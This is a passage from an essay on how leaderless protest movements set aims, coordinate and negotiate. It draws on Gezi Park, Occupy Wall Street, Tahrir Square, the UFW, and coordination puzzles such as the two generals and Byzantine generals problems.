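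Chavez fired or drove out the UFW's veterans, and control passed to his relatives and dependents. The union stopped organising. According to Religion Dispatches, it had 70,000 workers under contract at its height and no more than 5,000 by the time of the review. Marshall Ganz's website describes a similar fall, from 60,000 members to about 5,000.

Chavez could now count on more obedience, but the people who might have told him he was wrong were gone. Central command lets an organisation settle on a plan and enforce it, but doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

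Ganz is again an interested party, as he resigned in 1981 over the direction Chavez was taking. Wells and Villarejo conclude that a shift in the union's own strategy caused the first and sharpest decline in what the 1975 Act achieved, which supports Ganz at least for the early years. Many observers instead blame the union's decline on a less friendly political climate.

Accounts of Chavez must now also address allegations that he abused women and girls, which the New York Times reported in March 2026. Dolores Huerta, who organised alongside him, says he assaulted her (CBS News, *Labor leader Dolores Huerta says she was assaulted by Cesar Chavez*, 2026).

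### What a march tells a government

Ganz looks at how leaders arrive at a plan, while Tufekci (2017), in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, looks at what a movement can do to its opponent and how the opponent judges that ability. In her account, narrative capacity is the ability to draw attention to an issue and persuade people to see it the movement's way. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt normal activity, for instance by occupying a central square. Electoral capacity is the ability to unseat politicians, and she treats the power to change institutions as closely related.

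A movement can be strong in one capacity and weak in another. The young Egyptians who filled Tahrir Square in 2011 told their story to the world and brought central Cairo to a halt, but many boycotted the first elections after Mubarak fell. Some told Tufekci that elections never change anything, although they had never lived under an elected government. Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police killings of Black people, gained most in narrative capacity. In the year after the teenager Trayvon Martin was killed in 2012, the share of young Americans who thought the police treated Black people unfairly rose from 42 to 63 per cent. Tufekci thinks social media explains at least part of the rise.

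She treats protests as signals of these capacities, and a signal is only convincing if it would be hard to fake. Suppose a huge march is worth 5 units of effort to any movement, and staging one takes a well-organised movement 2 units and a disorganised one 8. Only the organised movement will march, so a government that sees a march can infer that the movement behind it is organised. If phones then reduce the effort to 1 unit for everybody, both kinds of movement will march. The government can still infer that many people are angry, but not whether they could do anything else.

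Before mobile phones, organising a protest took a great deal of work. To announce the Montgomery bus boycott, Jo Ann Robinson and two students spent a night printing 52,000 leaflets, and the city's 68 African American organisations helped get one into almost every Black home within a day. Boycotters then ran a car pool of about 325 vehicles for much of a year.

The March on Washington of August 1963 took six months to prepare. The organisers arranged 22 first-aid stations and kept mayonnaise out of the sandwiches because it could spoil in the heat. Just before the march, some organisers thought the speech written by John Lewis, a student leader, was too radical. Lewis agreed to change it after Martin Luther King and the veteran organiser A. Philip Randolph personally appealed to him. People who could settle this dispute at the last minute could probably also agree on what to do after the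 march.

Tufekci uses the term "network internalities" for the trust and experience in making decisions that people gain by doing dull work together. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry equipment for inexperienced climbers on Everest. The climbers may reach the summit, but they are in trouble if anything goes wrong.

A protest's strength as a signal also depends on the danger to those who take part. Tufekci notes that a Chinese dissident's tweets could be a stronger signal than many of the American anti-war marches she attended. A crowd that gathers in two days is therefore a strong signal if the government shoots protesters. Her comparison is also rather hard on recent protests, since she compares them with one of the most successful movements in American history. AWOC, by comparison, never found a strategy that worked, despite having money, the backing of a national federation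 and years in the fields.

### Tactical freeze at Gezi Park

In 2013 a small group camped in Gezi Park, in central Istanbul, to stop the government from razing it. News of a dawn raid on their tents spread on Twitter, and within days the protest grew into the largest spontaneous movement in Turkey's history. In a survey by the polling firm KONDA, 93 per cent of participants said they had come as ordinary citizens, not on behalf of any organisation. Volunteers ran a kitchen, a clinic and a library.

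When the government invited a delegation to talks, nobody knew who should go. The government first chose people with no connection to the movement, including television actors, and protesters in the park jeered. It then invited activists and heads of organisations that had taken part, whom many protesters found more acceptable. Tufekci argues that by not choosing its own representatives, the movement had let the government choose them.

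The second group met the prime minister, and at about three in the morning the crowd in the park heard his offer of a popular vote on the park's future. Some people cheered and others booed. The next day they split into groups of several hundred and talked for about nine hours. They reached no decision because nobody had settled who could take part or how the discussions would lead to one. Some protesters began taking down their tents, while others stayed. Some wanted to declare victory and leave a single tent as a symbol. The prime minister announced that he had made his offer and that the protesters should leave, and a few hours later the police cleared the park.

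Gezi is one of Tufekci's main examples of tactical freeze. A frozen movement cannot agree on a new tactic, so it goes back to the one that first brought people together, which was the last thing everyone agreed on. People had also come to love the occupation for its own sake. After the eviction, protesters held forums in other parks to keep the "spirit of Gezi" alive, but attendance dwindled and those who came made no decisions. Within a year the ruling party had won two major elections.

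A movement with recognised leaders might have done no better. Some officials told Tufekci they had wanted a negotiated end, but others had opposed any concession for fear of encouraging more protests, so the offer might not have held. The protesters did save the park, at least for a time, but they could not decide together whether to take the offer.

Movements can avoid tactical freeze. The American civil rights movement moved from boycotts to sit-ins to freedom rides, in which activists rode interstate buses to challenge segregation. In Spain, a small group left the 2011 protest movement and founded the political party Podemos, despite much internal resistance. No one had the authority to stop them, a lack of authority also seen at Gezi, where no one could authorize a delegation.

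### Supplying the field hospitals in Cairo

Leaderless movements can be very good at practical work. When Egyptian security forces clashed for days with protesters around Tahrir Square in November 2011, volunteer doctors set up field hospitals. But people on Twitter passed on old requests for supplies along with new ones, so some hospitals had too much and others lacked essentials.

Ahmed, a 22-year-old pharmacy student living in a Gulf state, opened an account called @TahrirSupplies. He told Tufekci that his inspiration was a Cairo cupcake shop that had advertised well on social media. Three women in their early twenties joined him, two in Cairo and one in London. None of the four had worked in logistics, and they had never met. They contacted the doctors, listed each hospital's needs on a public spreadsheet and told volunteers who had supplies where to deliver them. Within a day, by Tufekci's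 account, they were coordinating almost all the supplies for ten field hospitals. When the hospitals needed two machines for eye surgery, the group raised over $40,000 in less than five hours.

The four had more help than the story suggests. Massoud (2011), in *Egypt*, counted more than twelve makeshift hospitals and described doctors who had learned emergency medicine during nine months of unrest. Egypt Independent reported that the Egyptian Red Crescent and the Arab Medical Union also ran field stations. For a time the group was also a single point of failure. Twitter froze its account for posting too often, and a journalist with contacts at the company had to get it restored.

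Still, the achievement was real, and it worked because hardly anyone disagreed about the aim. Every doctor wanted bandages to go where they were short. Each donor could decide alone whether to help, and a donor who refused did not stop the others. The four could say which hospital needed anaesthetic, but tracking supplies well gave them no authority to decide whether the crowd should leave the square or what it should accept from the generals who then ruled Egypt.

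### Informal leaders

A group with no official leaders usually has some people with more influence than others. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) drew this lesson from the American women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected formal structure on principle. She argued that no group can be structureless for long. Without rules about who decides, friends who talk outside meetings tend to make the decisions, and other members may not know how or why. The group cannot remove these informal leaders because it never chose them.

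If a movement refuses to name a spokesperson, journalists will choose one. Other members resent that person, who has influence but no mandate. Social media has made this worse. In Egypt, Wael Ghonim left social media for two years, mainly because of attacks from fellow activists.

Freeman wanted groups to delegate particular tasks to particular people, hold them to account, rotate the jobs, spread authority widely and share information with everyone, rather than adopt an ordinary hierarchy. She also accepted that an unstructured group could work well if it was small, its members were alike and in constant touch, and its task was specific and needed little specialised skill. The four volunteers behind @TahrirSupplies fit most of that description.

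Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, in the journal Black Rose (1974), defended small leaderless groups. She thought people who know and trust one another can notice when someone is dominating and deal with it directly, while formal offices give dominant people something to capture. Chavez's last years in charge of the UFW support her point about formal offices. Informal leaders can also be enough to get a movement to try something new, as in Hong Kong in 2019.

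But Levine's remedy relies on people knowing one another, which is impossible in a crowd of 100,000. Informal leaders can persuade people who are willing to listen, but they have much more trouble when a plan needs everyone's cooperation and some members disagree, as when a government will make concessions only if everyone leaves the park.

### Five tests

Whether a movement won is a poor measure of its strategic capacity, because a well-run movement can lose to a stronger opponent and a badly run one can get lucky. It is better to ask whether it could do five things. For the thirty neighbours who are campaigning against a new road, they would look like this:

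- **Set an aim.** The neighbours agree on whether they want the road cancelled or merely moved, and most of them act accordingly.
- **Change course.** When the builders start working at night, the neighbours drop their daytime blockade and try something else together, such as a lawsuit.
- **Make and keep a bargain.** Somebody can accept the councillor's compromise route on behalf of all thirty, and the blockade then ends.
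- **Restrain members.** The neighbours can stop whoever is slashing the diggers' tyres, or at least convince the council that it will not happen again.
- **Hold gains.** If the council revives the old route two years later, enough of the campaign still exists to make it back down.

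## How people agree on a course of action without a centre

A message can reach everyone in a group without leading anyone to act. Suppose thirty neighbours want to block the entrance to a building site on Monday morning. The police are unlikely to arrest thirty people but would readily arrest five, so each neighbour will go only if most of the others do. Somebody texts everyone a proposal to meet at seven, and everyone likes the idea. But nobody can see who else has read the message, so each neighbour has to guess how many others will go, knowing that they are guessing too.

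In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) calls this a coordination problem, and anti-government protest is one of his main examples. People facing one need common knowledge of the plan, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. He imagines two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each would like to go, but only with the other. One sees the other look up at the shout but stays on board because he can't tell whether she knows he heard it too.

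Baran's networks were good at getting a message to everyone. But extra links don't necessarily create common knowledge, because it also depends on what people believe about one another.

### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists study the difficulty of agreeing without a centre through a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses it in detail. Two divisions of an army, each led by a general, are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

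General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. General B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, and so will not attack. B realises this and sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and so can't be sure that A will attack. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and then A is in doubt again. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

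No number of confirmations is enough. If some number were, there would be a smallest number that works. The general who sends the last of those messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two generals always attack together, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have worked, which is a contradiction. So the generals never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

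Halpern and Moses prove that with unreliable messengers, no procedure can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack. Perfectly reliable messengers may not be enough either. Suppose a message arrives either at once or a minute later, and doesn't state when it was sent. Each further level of knowing that the other general knows then takes another minute, so the generals never reach common knowledge, which requires endless levels. Strictly speaking, people can never gain common knowledge of anything new, because no two listeners take in an announcement at exactly the same instant.

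People do coordinate, so most tasks must require less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses think that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, and that most groups need only act at roughly the same time.

### Accepting some risk

General A could decide to attack at dawn whatever happens and send ten messengers, each with an even chance of getting through. B attacks if at least one of them arrives. A then attacks alone only if all ten fail, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. This assumes that the messengers' fates are independent, but an enemy who has found the path may catch all ten.

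Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that confirmations can make things worse even for people who are willing to take a chance. In a simplified version of the game, Ann and Ben each choose between staying at home and a risky joint venture. The venture works only if both join in and conditions are right, which they usually aren't. Only Ann learns whether conditions are right. If they are, her computer automatically sends Ben a message, his computer replies, hers replies to the reply, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Each person gains 1 if the venture succeeds, and anyone who tries alone loses 2.

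If Ben hears nothing, conditions are probably wrong, so he stays at home. If Ann's computer has sent a message and received no reply, either the message got lost (a 10 per cent chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (a 9 per cent chance). The probability that Ben heard nothing is therefore 10/19, or about 53 per cent. If Ann goes ahead, she can expect at best 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, a loss of about 0.58, so she stays at home as well. If Ben has received one message and no answer to his reply, he can work out that Ann is probably in this position. The same argument applies however many messages get through.

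Ann and Ben would do better if their computers sent one message and no replies. Ann could then go ahead with a 90 per cent chance that Ben had heard and would join her. Her expected gain would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. General A's ten messengers also help because he isn't waiting for an answer.

Rubinstein's result also requires that both players are perfectly rational, that each is certain the other is rational, that each is certain of the other's certainty, and so on without end. If they have slight doubts about this, they may be able to cooperate. Most people would probably act after exchanging a dozen confirmations.

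### Public signals

Halpern and Moses use another puzzle to show the power of a public announcement. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's mud but not their own, so both already know that at least one child is muddy. Their father announces this anyway, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy. Since he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and when their father asks again they both say yes.

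Their father's announcement let each child know what the other knew, even though it contained nothing about the mud that they hadn't already seen. If he had told each of them the same thing privately, they would have learned nothing useful.

Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, argues that a conspicuous event gives people common knowledge at once, probably through a simple feeling that the event is out in the open. They don't have to think through an endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. When the boy in Andersen's story says that the emperor is naked, the onlookers learn only that everybody else has noticed too, which is enough to turn deference into ridicule. Chwe explains rallies and public ceremonies in the same way, and notes that censors usually restrict public communication most severely.

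This suggests that a leader can help people coordinate, largely apart from giving orders. If everyone listens to the same person, and knows that everyone else does, that person's speech can settle where to meet on Monday. A movement with many channels may have to wait for an event nobody could miss, such as an arrest or a killing, before its members can coordinate.

The pattern of friendships matters as well. Suppose Rosa, Sam, Tariq and Una would each join a protest if they were sure that at least three of the four were going. All four are willing. They all know who is friends with whom, but each knows only that their own friends are willing. Rosa's only friends in the group are Sam and Una, and so are Tariq's, so the friendships form a square. Rosa knows that three people are willing, including herself. But Sam doesn't know about Una, so he would go only if he knew that Tariq was willing,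 and Rosa doesn't know whether Tariq is. She can't count on Sam, so she stays at home. The other three stay at home for the same reason.

Now suppose that Rosa, Sam and Una are all friends with one another and Tariq is friends only with Una. There are still four friendships, but Rosa, Sam and Una now each know that all three are willing, and know that the others know it, so they can go. Chwe uses this kind of reasoning to explain why close-knit groups often organise protests better than looser ones, even though news travels through them more slowly.

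Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, found that one network can be better for coordination than another with far more links. In his model, people join in stages, from initial to late adopters. The helpful links are those that let people in each stage learn about the earlier stages, or that create common knowledge within a stage.

Jackson (2016) modelled a population deciding whether to revolt and found that people may manage it when they know almost nothing about one another's views, or when they know a great deal. But if each person knows about only a few others, nobody may revolt. Someone whose few acquaintances are all content will stay at home, and others who expect this will stay at home too. In the same model, a mass protest can be an essential step because the costly signal that Tufekci described also reaches other people considering joining.

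### Plans made beforehand

Halpern and Moses proved that when any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. But some things do become common knowledge without messages. If everyone has an accurate clock, then at five o'clock everyone knows that it is five o'clock and that everyone else knows it. So if two generals agree, before they part, to attack at dawn on the third day, they need no messenger to coordinate the attack.

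The neighbours could likewise agree in January that if diggers appear, everyone will be at the gate at seven the next morning. This works if they can all see the diggers. If only a few can, those few have to tell the rest, and the original problem returns. It also returns if the neighbours want to change the plan, for example because the police have learned of it.

This may partly explain tactical freeze. Occupying a square is one plan that everyone in a movement knows everyone else knows. A better tactic that only half of them have heard of is riskier for each person to try, even if they would all prefer it.

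### When some of the participants are traitors

Unlike the two generals, who trusted each other, the generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) include traitors, though their messengers always get through. The traitors represent faulty computer components, which can send different readings to different parts of a system. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and if a loyal commander gives an order, they must follow it, whatever the traitors tell them.

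With three generals, a single traitor can prevent the loyal ones from agreeing. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Smith and Jones. Smith receives an order to attack, but Jones tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Jones is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Smith cannot tell which. He must obey the order if the commander is loyal, and because he cannot tell the two cases apart, he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Jones who has been ordered to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make Smith attack while Jones retreats.

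With four generals, the loyal ones can still agree if one is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has at least two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

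Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be disloyal. A movement of ten cells could tolerate three treacherous ones, but a movement of nine could tolerate only two. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

The procedure also requires many messages. For ten cells to cope with three traitors, each order must go through four rounds of relaying, and the last round alone can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, though the cells could combine some of them. If all ten cells want to share their opinions and vote, they have to run the procedure ten times. With only ten cells, every cell must also be able to contact every other directly, know who sent each message, and notice when a message has failed to arrive. An underground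 organisation usually tries to avoid that much contact.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If a treacherous commander signs an order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the orders and see that he is lying. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups with any number of traitors, as long as the loyal members can reach one another through other loyal members. The generals still have to relay messages many times. The method also depends on the signatures being impossible to forge, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to forge them.

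Even with signatures, the theory assumes that everyone knows who the generals are and that the loyal ones always follow the procedure. The crowd at Gezi Park had neither a fixed membership nor an agreed procedure. In a movement that anyone can join, one infiltrator with ten accounts might count as ten members, and the limit of a third would offer little protection.

Lamport and colleagues suggest that the generals decide by majority vote. A few traitors could then change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argue that neither choice could be called bad in that case. That may be reasonable for computers comparing measurements, but a movement evenly split over whether to accept a government's offer might be badly harmed if undercover police cast the deciding votes.

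### Who talks to whom

In the Byzantine generals problem, it matters more that the loyal generals act alike than that their plan is clever. Experiments on small groups have studied how the pattern of communication affects the quality of their decisions. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (Guetzkow and Simon, 1955) describes a task in which each person gets some of the information, and the group has to assemble it, reach a decision and issue orders.

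In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, an early study of this kind at MIT, Leavitt (1949) put people in groups of five and let them exchange written notes only along fixed lines. In a "wheel", four people could write only to the fifth. In a "circle", each person could write to two neighbours, and a "chain" was a circle with one link missing. In the wheels, the person at the hub soon took on the job of collecting the facts and sending out the answer. The circles had no stable leader, sent more messages and made more mistakes, but their members enjoyed the work more. However, the puzzle was easy and had a single right answer, and the person at the hub needed no special judgement to find it.

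Too much communication can hinder a group working on a harder problem. In computer simulations that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007, group members tended to copy the best solution they could see. In a dense network, a fairly good idea quickly reached everyone, and nobody kept working on alternatives that might have turned out better. Groups with slower communication took longer but often found better solutions. If all thirty neighbours hear on the first evening that a blockade worked somewhere else, none of them may read the planning law.

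Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found something similar with real people in *Facts and Figuring*. They gave a complex problem to networks of sixteen people and varied how clustered the networks were, or how much each person's contacts were also in contact with one another. Clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with a narrower range of theories about it. The tight circle of friends that let Rosa, Sam and Una act together could therefore also lead them to stop looking for alternatives too soon.

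### The Shredder Challenge

None of these experimental groups had an enemy. In 2011 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $50,000 to whoever could piece together five shredded documents, and nearly 9,000 teams entered. One team, led from the University of California, San Diego, recruited 3,500 people in a week by promising them shares of the prize, according to Federal News Network. Anyone who found the right place for a piece would get a dollar, the person who had recruited them 50 cents, and that person's recruiter 25 cents. The volunteers worked on the same puzzle through a website.

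The team had two documents left when the sabotage began. In Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned on Me*, one of the team's leaders describes opening his laptop and seeing the assembled scraps fly apart, undoing thousands of hours of work within seconds. More attacks followed. An anonymous emailer taunted the team about its security, called crowdsourcing "basically cheating", and claimed to have recruited helpers from the message board 4chan and hidden behind proxy servers.

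In *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*, Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014) later analysed the records of every move. One attack they timed consisted of 19 minutes of destruction in two bursts, with 54 minutes of recovery between them. Two people did almost all the damage. Many crowdsourcing enthusiasts had expected a large enough crowd to filter out mistakes and even malice. The team started strongly but finished sixth, according to UC San Diego. Three programmers from San Francisco won, using software that suggested which pieces might match.

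The Byzantine limit of one third protects a group only if it checks each decision with many members before acting. In this project, a single volunteer could move pieces that dozens of others had placed, so the limit gave no protection even though only two of the 3,500 volunteers were saboteurs. Requiring several volunteers to approve each move would have made sabotage harder but the project much slower. Scattering a puzzle is also easier than assembling it, and adding volunteers doesn't remove this advantage for an attacker.

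Before the attacks, the crowd had worked together well without much discussion, largely because anyone could check whether two scraps fitted together. DARPA had chosen the aim, the organisers had built the website, and the prize money gave people a reason to recruit their friends. The volunteers never had to decide together which document was worth reading or whether to give up.

### Playing chess against a crowd

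In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, began an online game against a crowd that anyone could join. Each side had 24 hours for a move, and the crowd chose its moves by vote, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025). Chess.com, the host, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves, when the crowd forced the same position to occur three times.

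*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that more than 143,000 people had signed up by the end of the game and that they cast 508,000 votes. That is about 16,000 votes a move, or roughly one for every nine people who had joined by the end. The team choosing each move was therefore much smaller than the headlines suggested, though still enormous.

The crowd nearly lost the game on the fifth move, when 35 per cent of the voters chose a bishop move that would have cost them a piece. The winning alternative received only 700 more votes. Five experienced players coached the team and posted analysis, and members wrote more than 30,000 forum comments. One coach, Dane Mattson, said that the discussion became more organised as the game went on. People began to look out for moves that might lose the game, and to agree in advance on how they would answer Carlsen's likely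 replies. Carlsen thought that the crowd had played soundly, if not very adventurously, and had given him no real chances after the opening.

A single draw isn't strong evidence that crowds play well. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* notes that in a similar game in 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of around 70,000 players after 29 days. Carlsen had beaten a crowd of Norwegians in 2014, and Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World" in 1999. Anyone with a phone can also use a chess program far stronger than Carlsen, so it is hard to know how much of the crowd's good play was its own.

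The coaches worked much like informal leaders, since they could persuade the voters but not overrule them. Their job was easier because the rules of chess and the website had already settled most of what divides a protest movement. Everyone knew what counted as winning. They could all see the whole board, and knew that everyone else could. The website controlled who could vote, counted the votes and announced the result, and Carlsen had to wait for the crowd's move before making his own. Unlike a government facing a protest movement, he couldn't arrest the coaches, shut down the forum or make a separate deal with half the voters.

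The website also played only the move with the most votes. The 35 per cent who wanted to move the bishop had to accept the result, though they could try to persuade the others again the next day. In a street protest, an outvoted minority can carry out its own plan anyway.

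## Negotiating without leaders

To bargain with an opponent, a group needs a list of demands and some idea of which ones it would give up to win the others. It also needs someone with the authority to make that trade, and a way to get its members to end their campaign once a deal is made.

Suppose a councillor tells the thirty neighbours that the road will go ahead, but that if the blockade ends this week, the council could either route the road around the wood or build a noise barrier. The neighbours whose gardens back onto the route want the barrier, and the rest care about the wood. Unless they have settled which matters more, nobody can answer for the group. If two of them answer anyway, the other twenty-eight may ignore them. Even if twenty-nine go home, the builders can't work while one stays chained to a digger.

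### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose a government would gain 100 from an end to the protests and lose 40 by making the concession that protesters want. If the protests are certain to stop, the government gains 60 by conceding. If the negotiators have only a probability *p* of ending the protests, its expected gain is 100*p* − 40, which is positive only when *p* is above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, the government expects to lose 10, so it refuses.

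A dispersed movement can fall below 40 per cent even if its members are fairly reliable. Suppose it has ten groups, each able to keep the disruption going alone, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of honouring the deal. The chance that all ten honour it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The requirement is less severe if the government also values partial calm.

Protesters have the same difficulty with the government. Their strength is the crowd, so once the crowd has gone home the government can break its promise. If staying would give them a 30 per cent chance of winning the concession, they should leave only if they think the government is more than 30 per cent likely to keep its word. That threshold is a little lower if staying is dangerous.

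Making the concession in stages can help. Suppose the government makes it in four monthly parts, each a loss of 10, and stops if the protests resume. If the negotiators turn out to control nobody, the government loses 10 instead of 40, and if they can deliver calm throughout, it still gains 60. The deal is worth trying if the chance that they can deliver calm is better than one in seven. But some concessions, such as a president's resignation, can't be divided or taken back.

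### How Occupy made decisions

In July 2011 the magazine Adbusters called for a "Tahrir moment" near Wall Street. Activists, many of them veterans of earlier protests, spent August planning an occupation in open meetings, and about 2,000 people turned up on 17 September. *Changing the Subject* (Milkman, Luce and Lewis, 2014) draws on interviews with 25 core activists and a survey of 729 people at a rally the following May. One planner recalled that they had expected the police to break up the camp after perhaps two days. The police let it stay, then pepper-sprayed peaceful protesters on 24 September and arrested 700 on the Brooklyn Bridge a week later. The publicity brought in many more people. By mid-October, demonstrations were under way or planned in 951 cities.

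The camp's only official decision-making body was the General Assembly, which anyone could attend. The crowd relayed each speaker's words by repeating them in unison, and people showed approval or disapproval with hand signals. The assembly aimed for consensus, and anyone with a strong enough objection could block a proposal. Overriding a block took a 90 per cent vote, so any 41 people in a meeting of 400 could stop a decision.

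In the second week, a small group presented a draft declaration that described a united "human race" beyond divisions of race, gender and class. Some South Asian activists, most of whom had never been to the park before that evening, blocked the draft because they thought this wording erased centuries of oppression. After about two hours of argument, the assembly agreed on different wording. Many participants later cited this as an example of the process working, and it probably did produce a statement that more people could accept. But anyone negotiating for Occupy would have had to warn the other side that newcomers might arrive the next evening and block the deal.

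The assembly slowed as hundreds and sometimes thousands of people attended. More than 100 working groups handled food, sanitation, outreach and other matters, and some of them decided by majority vote. In October the assembly agreed to create a Spokes Council, to which each active group would send a delegate, rotating the job among its members. According to Milkman and colleagues, the council was meant to inform the assembly and could not make decisions, though some activists feared that it would create a hierarchy. It first met on 7 November, eight days before the police cleared the park.

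### The drummers and the neighbours

When people living near Occupy Wall Street's park complained about drumming that went on for more than ten hours a day, local politicians tried to negotiate a settlement. Shapiro and Colvin (2011), in *Occupy Wall Street Negotiations With Downtown Residents Failing*, report that on 13 October Manhattan's borough president announced that Occupy had accepted a "Good Neighbor Policy", which limited drumming to two hours a day. As soon as he finished, an Occupy representative took the microphone and said that the group had not agreed on the drumming. The next day, other representatives told residents that Occupy had approved the policy but that they couldn't promise to enforce it.

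Ro Sheffe, who chaired a committee of the local community board, said the people he met were always reasonable, but nothing changed afterwards. He told reporters that the protesters seemed unable to agree on anything that anyone could enforce. Brookfield, the park's owner, had postponed cleaning the park to allow a few days for talks. Mayor Michael Bloomberg doubted that the company could even work out whom to talk to.

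Occupy's own mediators then persuaded the drummers to accept a limit of four hours a day, in two sessions. According to the movement's blog, quoted in KALW's *Occupy Wall Street Drummers Generate Loud Debate* (2011), drumming had fallen sharply but still exceeded both the assembly's limit and the drummers' own limit. A 19-year-old former "head drummer" complained that the people trying to restrain the drummers were "becoming the government we're trying to protest".

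Even so, the partial reduction helped. On 25 October the community board voted to keep supporting the occupation, on conditions that included the two-hour limit (WHQR, 2011). The board was an unusually patient opponent. It sympathised with the protest, had already met the protesters seven times, and wanted only quieter evenings. A government deciding whether to withdraw a tax or remove a president would probably be less patient.

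### Whether to make demands

Occupy never adopted a list of demands. A few weeks into the occupation, some protesters formed a Demands Working Group to write one. Truthout's *Protesters Debate What Demands, if Any, to Make* describes a meeting of 25 of them, where Shawn Redden, a history teacher, quoted Frederick Douglass: "Power concedes nothing without a demand." The General Assembly denied that the group spoke for the movement.

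Many activists thought that refusing to make demands was a deliberate and clever choice. Someone with student debt and someone who had lost a house could both join a protest against Wall Street, whereas a specific demand would have made some people feel that the protest wasn't for them. The survey by Milkman and colleagues gives this some support. When they asked people at the May 2012 rally for the main issues that had led them to support Occupy, nearly half mentioned inequality or "the 1%", but only 17 per cent mentioned student debt or access to education, and 12 per cent health care. But a movement that had begun by demanding debt relief would have attracted more people who wanted it, so the variety of the crowd was partly a result of making no demands.

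Brookings' *Not So Demanding*, published while the Occupy camp was still standing, argued that the movement was right to make no demands yet. Congress would almost certainly have ignored them, which would have made the movement look weak. The lack of demands also left friendly politicians free to choose their own response. President Obama, for example, had just changed the repayment rules for student loans, which helped many of the protesters.

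Politicians who are free to choose how they respond to a movement can put it at a disadvantage by offering only a minor concession. A group that has ranked its demands can at least reject that concession and ask for something better, and others can tell whether it succeeded.

### After the eviction

The police cleared Zuccotti Park on 15 November 2011 and closed camps in other cities at around the same time. Better negotiators probably would not have saved the camp, since the community board that the protesters had kept on their side had no power to protect it. Some activists admitted they were relieved. The camp had come to shelter many homeless people, some of them mentally ill, and the assembly struggled to tell police informers from people who were just disruptive.

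Occupy's networks continued without the park. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, Occupy activists began organising relief within a day. In a few weeks they coordinated more than 50,000 volunteers and collected nearly $600,000, by their own count. Like the Cairo volunteers who supplied field hospitals, they were doing a job whose purpose hardly anyone disputed.

The main argument that Occupy succeeded is that it changed what Americans talked about. Common Dreams (2012) published a count of how often four large newspapers used the phrase "income inequality". From June to September 2011 they used it between 8 and 15 times a month. They used it 44 times in October, 52 in November and 64 in January, though 13 of the January stories concerned Obama's State of the Union address. By March the figure had fallen to 16, so by this count most of the increase had disappeared within four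 months of the eviction.

Studies covering a longer period assess Occupy more favourably. Gaby and Caren (2016), in *The Rise of Inequality*, analysed 7,024 articles from eight newspapers and concluded that the movement increased coverage of inequality and shifted it towards subjects such as the minimum wage. They also argue that a radical movement can start a public debate but loses control of its content once better-placed people join in. Penny Lewis, one of the three scholars who studied Occupy in New York, repeated the count for ZNetwork's *Inequality After Occupy* and found over 2,000 news mentions of "income inequality" in December 2013, more than 50 per cent above Occupy's peak. She attributes much of this later rise to strikes by fast-food and Walmart workers.

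Occupy probably changed public debate, but other organisations had to turn that debate into proposals a legislature could vote on. The Fight for $15, a campaign by low-paid workers that began in 2012, demanded a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The Nation's *Fighting Inequality After Occupy Wall Street* reports that ten states and Washington, DC, later passed laws to raise their minimum wage to that level.

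Milkman and colleagues also give Occupy partial credit for several quicker concessions. New York extended a tax on millionaires, Bank of America dropped a planned fee, and Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act. Nobody negotiated any of these with the General Assembly. Other groups also pushed for all three outcomes, including technology companies on the piracy bill, so it's hard to tell how much Occupy contributed.

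### Egypt's search for someone to talk to

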